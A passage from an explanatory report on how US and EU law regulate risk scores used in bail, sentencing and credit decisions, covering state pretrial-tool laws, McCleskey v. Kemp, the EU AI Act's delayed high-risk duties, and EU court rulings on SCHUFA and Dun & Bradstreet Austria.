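Colorado's list of covered decisions does not include bail, sentencing or parole. No general federal law requires the makers of risk scores to test them for racial gaps or publish their formulas. The yearly reviews cover only PATTERN, the government's own tool, and *State v. Loomis* lets the maker of COMPAS keep its formula secret.

A few states go further in regulating pretrial risk tools. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind the tools to public inspection, lets defendants see how a tool calculated their scores, and prevents the tools' makers from using trade secrets to withhold evidence in a criminal case. A California law passed the same year requires local pretrial agencies, rather than the makers, to validate their tools at least every three years.

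Defendants can challenge a score under the Constitution, but they generally have to prove intentional discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study showing that killers of white victims were much more likely to receive a death sentence. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had intended to discriminate. A defendant whose only evidence is a score's unequal error rates would face the same obstacle.

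### European duties that have not yet begun

The European Union's AI Act covers all three fields. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who can get public health services, ranking emergency patients, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges apply the law. Many medical devices that contain AI also count as high-risk.

A developer of such a system will have to examine its training and test data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act permits developers to use sensitive data such as race for this purpose, under strict safeguards. When American auditors lack data on race, they often guess it from surnames. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, state in the instructions how accurate it is for particular groups. Before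 using a credit score, a lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties go well beyond American law, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure or set a maximum gap. A developer could equalize error rates or keep a single threshold and argue that either choice complies. For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

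None of these duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Only the Act's bans, such as the one on some crime predictions, already affect these fields.

European data protection law has more immediate effects on credit scores. After a lender refused a German applicant, the applicant asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant could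 not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not be responsible for the decision and the lender would not know the formula.

EU law allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are also entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to test the COMPAS formula. But an explanation of one person's score can't reveal a gap between groups, because finding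 one requires the results of many people.
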